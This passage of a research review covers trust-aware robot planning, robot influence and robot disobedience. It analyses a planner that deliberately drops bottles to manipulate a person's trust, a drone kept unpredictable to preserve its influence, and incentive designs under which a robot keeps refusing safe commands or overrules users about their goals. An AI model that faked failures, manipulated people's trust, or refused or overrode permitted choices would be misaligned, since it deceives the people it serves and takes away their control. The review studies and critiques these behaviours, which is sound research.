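| Belief that the robot will succeed | Lets it take a bottle | Lets it take the can | Lets it take the glass |
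|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 71% | 80% | 86% |

A doubtful person will often let the robot try a bottle, since a dropped bottle does no harm, but will almost never let it try the glass. If the robot reaches for the glass first, it usually loses the chance to move the most valuable object. If it first moves the bottles safely, the person's trust rises, and they are much more likely to let it move the glass. The planner finds this order by maximising the reward over the whole task, with no separate reward for trust.

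Chen and colleagues compared this trust-aware robot with a myopic one, which ignored trust and took the objects in order of reward, starting with the glass. Both robots always succeeded when people let them try. In the online study of 201 people, teams with the trust-aware robot earned more (p = 0.006), and people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. Teams with the trust-aware robot also earned more when another 20 people worked with a real robot, ten in each group (p = 0.004). Nobody stopped the trust-aware robot from taking the can, and two people stopped it from taking the glass, compared with seven for the myopic robot, a 71% drop.

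These results support starting with the safe objects, but they are weaker evidence for the trust model itself. A robot that always took the cheapest objects first might have done about as well, and the researchers did not test one. The trust model also fitted people's decisions only slightly better than a model without trust (log-likelihood −153.4 against −156.4), even though it had more parameters. Inferring trust should matter more when people's initial trust varies a lot, because the robot could then start with the glass when working with someone who already trusts it.

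Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups over the task. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because early successes raise trust more than later ones, so the few people who let the myopic robot take the glass first came to trust it much more. The trust-aware robot gained its advantage by choosing a good time to take the glass.

### Failing on purpose

The same planner behaves very differently when the robot is likely to fail. Chen and colleagues assumed the robot would drop the glass 90% of the time. If the person lets it try, the expected reward is $0.1 \times 3 - 0.9 \times 9 = -7.8$, so it is now better for the person to step in. The planner's first solution is for the robot to reach for the glass right away, before the person has come to trust it.

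The researchers then let the robot fail deliberately with any object and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3. In the new plan, the robot reaches for the can first to see how the person reacts. If they step in, it infers that their trust is already low and goes on to the glass without failing on purpose. If they let it continue, it infers that they trust it too much and deliberately drops the bottles, one after another, so that they will stop it when it reaches for the glass.

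This is sensible for the robot under these rewards. Three deliberate failures lose it at most 0.9 points, so they are worthwhile if they make the person about 12 percentage points more likely to rescue the glass. With the original bottle rewards, the robot would lose 3 points and would need to raise that probability by 38 percentage points.

This robot hasn't been tested with real people. In 10,000 simulated runs, its average reward was −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust. The difference shows that more trust isn't always better, but maximising trust makes little sense for a robot that drops nine glasses out of ten. Comparing the plan with leaving the glass alone, or with warning the person, would be more useful.

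Chen and colleagues describe the deliberate failures as calibration, meaning that they bring the person's trust into line with what the robot can do. There is something to this. The person really does trust the robot too much with the glass, both of them want the glass intact, and a few dropped plastic bottles are a small price. The researchers also note that their arm can't speak, which rules out the obvious alternative of telling the person. (A warning light would not need a voice.)

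But the robot corrects one false belief by creating another, that it can't move the bottles. This happens partly because the model has a single level of trust for all objects, so the robot can't lower trust in its handling of glass without lowering trust in its handling of everything else. Chen and colleagues suggest that measuring trust along several dimensions might be more accurate. It would also give the robot less reason to fake a failure.

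A more serious problem is that the model assumes people don't expect the robot to deceive them, so that their trust depends mainly on its ability. Deliberate failure exploits this assumption. Someone who found out that the robot had been dropping bottles on purpose would have a new reason to distrust it that the model can't represent. The plan works only while the person misunderstands what they are seeing, so I would call it manipulation, even though it is meant to protect them.

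The robot also plans the failure in the 2017 learning experiment, but there the arm really can't lift the full bottle. The person therefore learns something true, and would learn the same thing if they knew why the robot was trying. Starting with the plastic bottles is also honest, because every success is real. It can still mislead people if a robot uses its skill with bottles to win trust with glasses, which it handles badly. In the experiments, the robot handled both well.

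A robot can also use words to manage trust after a failure, and these can be dishonest too. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) studies how apologies, promises, explanations and denials affect trust when a delivery robot fails. It models trust as a hidden state that the robot estimates in real time, much as Chen and colleagues do. If a robot only maximised trust, a denial that restored trust would count as a success even if it was false.

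Designers can also set explicit requirements for trust. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to visit three junctions in order. The driver may take over when the car meets a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck, and each encounter can change the driver's trust in the car. The designers require that trust never fall below 2 on the seven-point scale, and that it have at least a 50% chance of being 6 or higher at the last junction. The car then chooses the route most likely to meet all the requirements. Yu, Dong and colleagues tested the method with 21 people in a driving simulator.

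A minimum like this would keep a robot from destroying someone's trust for a small gain in reward. It wouldn't stop the robot from faking a failure when trust is well above the minimum. Requiring high trust at the end could lead the car to pick roads where it looks good. To rule out deception, the designers would also have to restrict the ways the robot may change trust.

### Influence over many encounters

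More recent work by Sagheb and colleagues studies influence directly. They say that a robot influences a person if its behaviour changes how the person acts and earns the robot a higher reward than its original plan would have. This definition covers robots that coax someone to the better bottle, command them to turn a table or drop things on purpose. It doesn't consider whether the person is better off. In their driving studies, the car earned more reward when the human driver went slower, while the driver earned points for getting ahead.

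The main worry in this work is that a robot will lose its influence once people work out what it is trying to do. In one study, 11 people carried blocks across a room while a drone repeatedly crossed their path and tried to get them to let it pass first. To preserve its influence, the researchers gave the drone an extra reward for keeping people uncertain about its aim. It switched at random between backing off early and backing off only when someone came close. Over 25 encounters, it spent less time backing away than a drone that always yielded at the same distance (p < 0.001).

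In the study with 20 drivers, Sagheb and colleagues also tested a conventional controller with random noise added to its actions. Drivers still made more progress against this noisy car than against the car that modelled how they would change (p < 0.001), so adding noise alone did not have the same effect. Drivers also found the car that modelled them harder to predict than the noisy car, and felt that they had to change their own driving more when interacting with it.

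Unlike the faked failures, this kind of influence doesn't depend on a false belief. A driver who knows that the car is deliberately unpredictable still can't tell what it will do next. But drivers in Mun and colleagues' merging study trusted the most unpredictable car least. Mun and colleagues have since tested, on a real car, the version that alternates between openness and unpredictability. The car merged in front of a human driver ten times in a row, and the driver kept yielding. This shows that the method works in real time, but ten merges on a test site are little evidence of how commuters would feel after a month.

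Chen and colleagues use "trust" to mean confidence that the robot will succeed, which they measure with a questionnaire and build into the model. The trust term in the car's planner instead rewards the car for being predictable and accommodating. A person could be certain that a car will yield and still doubt that it can brake in time. A robot that helps at home would need to keep track of both kinds of trust.

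### Goals that people form in response

All these models take the person's possible goals as given. The person may learn how to reach a goal, follow a command to switch, or let the robot do more of the work, but never comes up with a new goal. *Robots That Take Initiative*, which considers robots that help without being asked, shows why this omission can matter.

Its example is a busy person who always makes a quick breakfast of scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. Once a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, they have time to make a vegetable omelette. A robot tuned to records of their old breakfasts isn't prepared for this change. The made-up numbers below give each breakfast's value to the person, minus the effort it takes them.

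| Robot's help | Scrambled eggs | Omelette |
|---|---|---|
| Makes toast and hash browns | 8 | 9 |
| Makes toast and chops vegetables | 6 | 11 |

The records contain only scrambled eggs, so the tuned robot makes hash browns, which is worth 8 instead of 6. The person then makes an omelette and gets 9. If the robot had anticipated this and chopped vegetables, they would have got 11.

The general result compares two robots. Let $V(\pi, g)$ be the value of the robot's policy $\pi$ when the person has goals $g$, and let $H(\pi)$ be the goals the person forms in response to that policy. The tuned robot uses the policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ that is best for the recorded goals. The theorem is that

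$$\max_{\pi} V(\pi, H(\pi)) \;\geq\; V(\pi_{\text{off}}, H(\pi_{\text{off}})).$$

This is true by definition, because $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is one of the policies on the left. The tuned robot does strictly worse whenever some other policy would serve the person's new goals better. Switching to that policy would raise the value if the person kept the new goals, and the person would change goals again only if that raised the value further. If the robot doesn't affect people's goals at all, tuning it to the records loses nothing.

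The argument holds only if people choose whatever goals are best for them given the robot's help, and the robot values the same things they do. Real people have habits, and some would keep making scrambled eggs even when another goal would be better for them. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, and the paper's experiments don't measure it because the simulated people couldn't form new goals.

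The experiments show how badly a robot can do when people respond to it in simpler ways. The researchers tested two existing systems that predict where a person will next want household objects and move them there in advance. On recorded behaviour, these scored 0.634 and 0.677 on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts both wrong moves and missed opportunities. When a language model played the person and could accept, undo or redirect each move, the scores fell to 0.216 and 0.002. The second system created about 1.6 extra actions for every action the person would have taken alone. The researchers' own system, which infers goals and learns from rejected moves, saved a net 17.7% of the person's actions.

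A robot's starting beliefs about a person's adaptability and compliance have a similar weakness if they come from records of people who worked with a robot that never gave way.

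## When the robot may be wrong about the better goal

The bottle and table robots insist because their designers ranked the goals, and nothing the person does can change the ranking. Whether insisting makes sense depends on whether the robot or the person has better information. HERB has information about its sensor that an inexperienced partner lacks, so the robot is better informed about the world. In the feeding study by Javdani and colleagues, the person was better informed about the goal itself, because only the user knew which marshmallow they wanted. Often each has information the other lacks. For example, the arm may have measured that the left bottle is close to its weight limit, while the person can see a crack in the right one.

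### Who should decide

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, work out the best arrangement when a person and an AI assistant want the same outcome but have observed different things. The assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait for the person to approve or stop the action. If one side knows everything the other knows, it can decide alone without making the outcome worse. So the assistant never needs to wait when it is that side, and it can always wait when the person is.

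When each side knows something the other doesn't, the best arrangement is usually mixed. In one example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
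|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the average rises to 1.75. Legacy code does little harm when it fails, so the opportunities lost by asking outweigh the harm prevented. Garber and colleagues also show that if the assistant can report everything it has observed, the person can decide alone. Here the average would then be 2, because the person would run the code only when it was compatible with the computer.

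This favours a robot arm that tells the person about the weight limit and leaves the choice to them. But the proof assumes that asking has no downside, that the person is perfectly rational and that there is only one decision. The proof also doesn't provide a simple rule for making robots defer more. In a variant of the example, when the person knows their operating system in more detail, the assistant does best to wait less often.

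### A robot that learns the reward from orders

Both sides in the file example know what each outcome is worth. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that doesn't. The person knows the reward and gives an order at each step, but sometimes gives a poor one. The robot infers the reward from the orders and chooses whether to follow the latest one. Its obedience is the probability that it does so:

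$$\mathcal{O} = P(a_R = o),$$

where $a_R$ is the robot's action and $o$ is the order. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it expects to earn compared with simply following the order:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a_R) - R(o)\big].$$

A robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, provided it picks the action with the highest expected reward given all the person's orders so far. This is because it receives each order before it acts, so obeying is always one of its options. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying, since $\Delta$ is zero whenever it obeys.

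The two robots behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational. In that case, any reward function that fits all the person's orders also makes the latest order the best action, so the robot that learns the reward obeys. If the person makes mistakes, that robot can learn the reward well enough to recognise some of them, but only after many orders and only if the true reward is among those it considers possible.

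Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between the same two bottles, one worth 11 to them and the other 10. Milli and colleagues model mistakes with the same exponential rule as in maximum-entropy inference, under which the person orders the better bottle about 73% of the time. The robot starts with no idea which bottle is better, so it does best to fetch the one the person has ordered more often.

| Order | Obedience | Robot's average reward | Autonomy advantage |
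|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 10.73 | 0 |
| Third | 0.80 | 10.82 | 0.09 |
| After very many | 0.73 | 11.00 | 0.27 |

If the person orders the better bottle only 60% of the time, the robot's long-run advantage is larger, at 0.40, but its advantage at the third order is only 0.05. Milli and colleagues point out that a robot has more to gain from disobeying an error-prone person but takes longer to learn when to disobey.

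This robot's disobedience is very different from the bottle robot's. Someone who orders the left bottle every time will get it every time, because this robot treats the orders as evidence of what the bottles are worth rather than of how adaptable the person is.

### When the robot's list of features is incomplete

Milli and colleagues describe each action by a list of features, such as a bottle's weight, and the robot learns how much the person cares about each one. The guarantee fails if the list leaves out something the person cares about. The robot then obeys less than it should and can do worse than a robot that always obeys.

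Suppose the bottles differ from round to round, and the heavier one is usually worth 1 more to the person, who still orders the lighter one by mistake 27% of the time. But in one round out of ten, the heavier bottle has a crack that makes it worth 4 less than the lighter one, and the person almost always orders the lighter one. A robot that considers only weight learns that heavier is better and treats every order for the lighter bottle as a mistake. It gains about 0.24 per round by correcting real mistakes but loses about 0.39 by fetching cracked bottles, so its autonomy advantage is −0.15. Plain obedience is better if cracks occur in more than about 6% of rounds.

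Extra features do much less harm than missing ones. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots that also tracked irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still eventually reached the maximum advantage. A robot that also tracks the colour of the label has more ways to explain a surprising order, so it is slower to dismiss the order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

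They also propose a test for missing features. The robot relies on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the reward function that makes the person's orders most probable. After hearing a single order, such a robot should nearly always follow it, because some reward function usually makes that order the best choice. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had heard no others. If it would have refused more than a small share of them, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it goes on obeying. In simulations with an initial period of ten orders, this robot outperformed one without the test when features were missing and did equally well when none were.

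With only two bottles, however, the test would miss the crack. A robot that knows only about weight can explain an order for either bottle, since the person may like heavy bottles or light ones. If there were a third bottle of medium weight and the person ordered it, a preference for more or less weight could not explain the choice, and the robot would have a sign that it was missing something.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) takes a more general approach, in which the robot estimates how well its best explanation accounts for the person's input and learns less from that input if the fit is poor. *GUIDER* (2026) describes a related system for shared autonomy, which returns control to the user when none of its candidate intentions explains what they are doing. Such a check would be hard to add to the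 bottle robot, because its model already explains someone who never stops pushing left as a person with zero adaptability.

In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the robot's list of possible goals doesn't include the person's. Eighteen people used a joystick to grasp an object that stood behind and between two others, while the robot's list included only the other two. Users trusted the robot less than direct control without its help (an average of 2.06 versus 4.33 on a seven-point scale) and were more frustrated with it (5.28 versus 1.61). One user thought the task was impossible. People could complete it only because the researchers had capped the robot's share of control at 80%, which left users enough control to overcome the robot's input.

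A robot that found the objects with its own camera did much better in the same task, with an average trust rating of 5.06. So the incomplete list caused the failure, not assistance itself. But 3 of the 18 people preferred direct control in every task, including one where the robot's list was complete.

### Asking about the missing reason

A robot that suspects a gap can ask about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. They keep the cup upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. The robot can't tell whether they don't care about the laptop or were too busy with the cup to think about it. In the model, the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ is

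$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is a feature, $\theta_i$ is how much it matters to the person and $\beta_i$ is how consistently they attend to it. If $\beta_i$ is zero, the demonstrations look the same whatever the value of $\theta_i$.

The robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure how to handle, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that address it. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, these questions helped the robot recover the person's preferences better than random queries did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the idea to questions in which the person compares options, and the robot again learned faster. But if the robot misjudges which features are unclear,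 it will ask about the wrong ones.

With either method, the robot can't ask about a feature that isn't on its list. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a way for people to teach new features by changing the scene, because some preferences concern objects and not the robot's motion. Pushing the joystick left doesn't show the robot that someone is objecting to the crack in the bottle on the right, but they could perhaps show this by swapping that bottle for an undamaged one.

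### A game in which only the robot sees the danger

The opposite case is a guide dog that refuses to step into the road because a car is coming. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this as a game between a leader, who proposes actions, and a follower, who obeys or disobeys. Disobeying leaves the situation unchanged. A proposed action can reach the goal, harm the leader or do neither. The follower can tell all three apart, but the leader can tell only whether an action reaches the goal.

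The leader earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm, and either event ends the game. The follower earns nothing for reaching the goal. It earns 1 for each harmful command it refuses and −1 for each harmless command it refuses. In a version meant for training robots, it also gets −1 for obeying a harmful command. If there is only one command to give, these rewards lead the follower to refuse harmful commands and obey all others, as intended.

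In longer games, the robot can gain reward from what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of situations where no command reaches the goal and every command that leads out is harmful. For example, a courtyard's only exits might open onto a busy road. The handler can't see the traffic and keeps proposing exits, and the robot earns a reward of 1 each time it refuses. Without discounting, the robot's total reward grows forever, while the handler never reaches the goal.

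Hornig and Mirsky argue that the leader can prevent this by repeating a command that would reach the goal. The follower then loses 1 with every refusal and gains nothing by waiting, so it obeys. They conclude that optimal play always reaches the goal if the goal is reachable, using backward induction (reasoning back from the last step of a game).

The argument works when the goal is one command away but fails when it is further off. Suppose four commands are possible at a street corner. Three lead into traffic, and one leads safely to a place from which the handler can reach the goal. The handler can't tell the four apart and picks one at random each time. A robot that obeys the safe command earns 1 for each harmful command it refuses before then, 3 on average, and nothing afterwards. A robot that refuses everything earns an average of 0.5 per command for as long as the game lasts. Without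 discounting, the robot therefore earns more by keeping the handler at the corner forever.

The handler can't apply pressure by repeating the right command because they don't know which one it is. Trying the four in turn doesn't help either, since three of every four commands are still harmful.

The result still fails when the game has a fixed last step. In a game of ten commands at this corner, the robot does best to refuse the safe command until only two commands remain. Under this policy, the handler reaches the goal 25% of the time, compared with 92% if the robot always let the safe command through. Discounting helps only somewhat, because with a discount factor of $\gamma$ the robot still gains by refusing safe commands if the share of harmful ones is above $1/(2\gamma)$, which is 56% for $\gamma = 0.9$.

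A robot that obeys every harmless command may still let the handler walk into a trap. Two safe streets may look the same to the handler when only one leads to the goal, and the robot has no reason to prefer that one. Hornig and Mirsky present it as an advantage that the follower needs no reward for reaching the goal, because designers can then focus on safety, but in longer games the lack of that reward is part of the problem.

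### Paying for refusals or charging for them

The disagreement penalty in the bottle task gives the robot the opposite incentive. The table compares the two, with the harm from the game added to the bottle robot's penalty.

| Robot's response | Intelligent Disobedience Game | Flat penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmful command | +1 | −0.32 |
| Refuses a harmless command | −1 | −0.32 |
| Obeys a harmful command | −1 | −1 |
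| Obeys a harmless command | 0 | 0 |

A robot with the flat penalty has no reason to prolong a conflict. But it would give in to a handler who kept repeating a harmful command, since it loses 1.28 by refusing four times and only 1 by obeying. The penalty is also the same whether a refusal saves someone's life or merely annoys them.

A simple fix is to give the robot a reward of 0 for refusing a harmful command and keep the game's two penalties of −1. A robot that makes no mistakes then earns 0, the maximum, wherever it is, so it gains nothing by staying near danger. It would still need a reward for progress to steer the handler away from dead ends.

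*When Robots Say No: The Empathic Ethical Disobedience Benchmark* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) combines both approaches in a simulator for training robots to refuse unsafe requests. The robot is penalized for every refusal, receives a bonus if the refused request was risky, and earns reward for progress. If the bonus were larger than the penalty, a robot that could influence what people ask for might still gain by attracting risky requests and refusing them.

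The simulations also show how hard it is to get the number of refusals right. A standard learning robot refused 14.2 times per episode with simulated people like those it had trained on, and 1.7% of risky requests ended in harm. With unfamiliar people and added disturbances, it refused 27.9 times per episode, yet 9.9% of risky requests ended in harm.

### The two bottles when the person has a hidden reason

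Hornig and Mirsky's follower acts like a robot with a safety limit. It would refuse to lift a dangerously heavy bottle, but it would never object to a bottle just because it is worth 10 instead of 11.

Milli and colleagues' robot would treat each push to the left as evidence about the bottles. We could add this to the 2017 model by including a chance that the person has a reason the robot can't see. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the person has noticed a crack in the right bottle that makes it worth 5 less than the left one instead of 1 more. Suppose also that a person who has noticed the crack never switches, and that anyone else is equally likely to have each of the five usual levels of adaptability. The next table assumes that the robot reads each refusal without error.

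| Refusals so far | Probability of a hidden reason | Expected advantage of the right bottle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.17 | −0.03 |

On a long path, the robot should still start by disagreeing. Doubt about which goal is better lowers the value of a first test only slightly, from 0.18 to about 0.16 ($0.95 \times 0.5 - 0.32$), because people with a hidden reason refuse and the robot can then give way.

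The doubt matters more near the end of the path. After one refusal with two steps left, a robot that is sure of its ranking carries on because it expects to gain a full point and lose only about 0.56 in penalties. With the doubt, the expected gain falls to 0.43, which is less than the expected penalties, so the robot should turn back. The main change should therefore be to the robot's tendency to overrule people because it has almost arrived.

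The two explanations for a refusal also affect how the robot treats the next person. If it has attributed the refusal to stubbornness, it will steer that person towards the same cracked bottle. If it has lowered its rating of the bottle instead, that person also benefits from the earlier refusal.

### The person's authority over their own goals

Even if the robot knows everything about the bottles, the choice may still be the person's to make, and making it may matter more to them than the result. Yang and colleagues use the term "robot-mediated paternalism" for robots that act for a user's benefit when the user may not know or share the aim. They cite evidence that older adults who feel more in control tend to have better physical and psychological health.

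In a survey of 21 people, third-party involvement lowered the sense of agency more than autonomy did. On a five-point scale, a robot that acted autonomously on the user's own program scored about 0.9 points lower than one the user controlled directly. A robot that an outside professional operated remotely scored about 2 points lower. A manufacturer's built-in ranking of goals is also a third party's decision, so letting users set the ranking themselves might remove much of the objection. The participants were all under 35 and only imagined using the robots.

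People who rely on assistive devices have a stronger claim to control, because a robot that overrules them may be taking away their only way to do something for themselves. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* describes an earlier three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries. Full autonomy took them much less effort, but those who used manual control were more satisfied on average at the end. The study doesn't show that disabled users always want less help. In the paper's own experiment, when people without a specified disability could set the robot's share of control with a dial, they chose nearly full autonomy in about a fifth of trials. The paper warns against applying its findings directly to disabled users, who may experience agency differently.

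Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, propose rules for when a person may override a robot's refusal. They would let users who accept liability override a refusal that protects only themselves, just as a surgeon may judge a risky approach necessary. They would not allow an override if the danger is to bystanders, who haven't consented to it. No one can override a refusal made because the task is impossible.

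They would also let users override refusals that the robot makes for ethical or legal reasons, after a dialogue with it. This is harder to defend. In one of their examples, a robot refuses to send phishing emails. The victims of those emails, like bystanders, haven't consented, and the user's liability doesn't protect them.

None of these rules quite covers a robot that prefers a bottle worth 11 when the user wants one worth 10. The user's bottle is neither dangerous nor impossible to lift, and the robot has no more urgent job. If users may accept a risk to their own safety, they should arguably also be free to accept a slightly worse bottle.

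### The case for intervening

The case for intervening is strongest when the person would change their mind if they knew what the robot knows, but there is no time to tell them. When a guide dog refuses to cross a road, it disobeys its handler's command but serves the handler's goal of crossing alive. Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that robots should be able to disobey in some situations, because a teammate that can only obey can't contribute its own knowledge.

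Mirsky describes five steps a robot should follow. It needs a standing objective, such as keeping the handler safe, and it needs to understand what the handler wants right now. It infers how the handler plans to get it and checks the plan against both objectives. If it finds a conflict, it mediates, which can mean asking a question or suggesting another route before it overrides the handler. A guide robot could object to a turn that is safe in itself because the route will later reach a crossing the handler can't manage.

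The bottle robot infers which bottle the person wants but not why, and it starts to oppose them without first asking a question or making a suggestion. Under Mirsky's scheme, it would override the person only as a last resort.

Mirsky also proposes that research start with fully cooperative settings and clearly defined boundaries, and that human designers keep ultimate control. But control by designers doesn't give the user any authority. A manufacturer could still decide that its robot arm may overrule the person in the wheelchair about bottles.

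### How people judge a refusal

Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 people, most of them aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, to rate robots in ten short written scenarios. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot either obeys, refuses and expresses concern, or refuses and offers to fetch a dolly. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.84 for the robots that obeyed, 6.11 for those that expressed concern and 6.20 for those that offered an alternative. Participants also judged offering an alternative to be the safest response.

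These ratings are far more favourable than the reactions in the firefighting game, where trust fell by almost half just after the robot declined to help. This is probably because players in the game couldn't see the person the robot was escorting, whereas every request in the written scenarios was plainly dangerous, so readers could judge for themselves that the robot was right. The players also needed the robot's help, while the readers had nothing to lose.

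The bottle robot is more like the robot in the game, because the person sees the arm turn away but not why. *Legible Shared Autonomy* adds that users often notice a robot's mistaken inference only after the arm has moved well off course, and then have to make large corrections. No robot in the written scenarios refused a harmless request, so the ratings can't show how people would judge one that insisted on a slightly better bottle.
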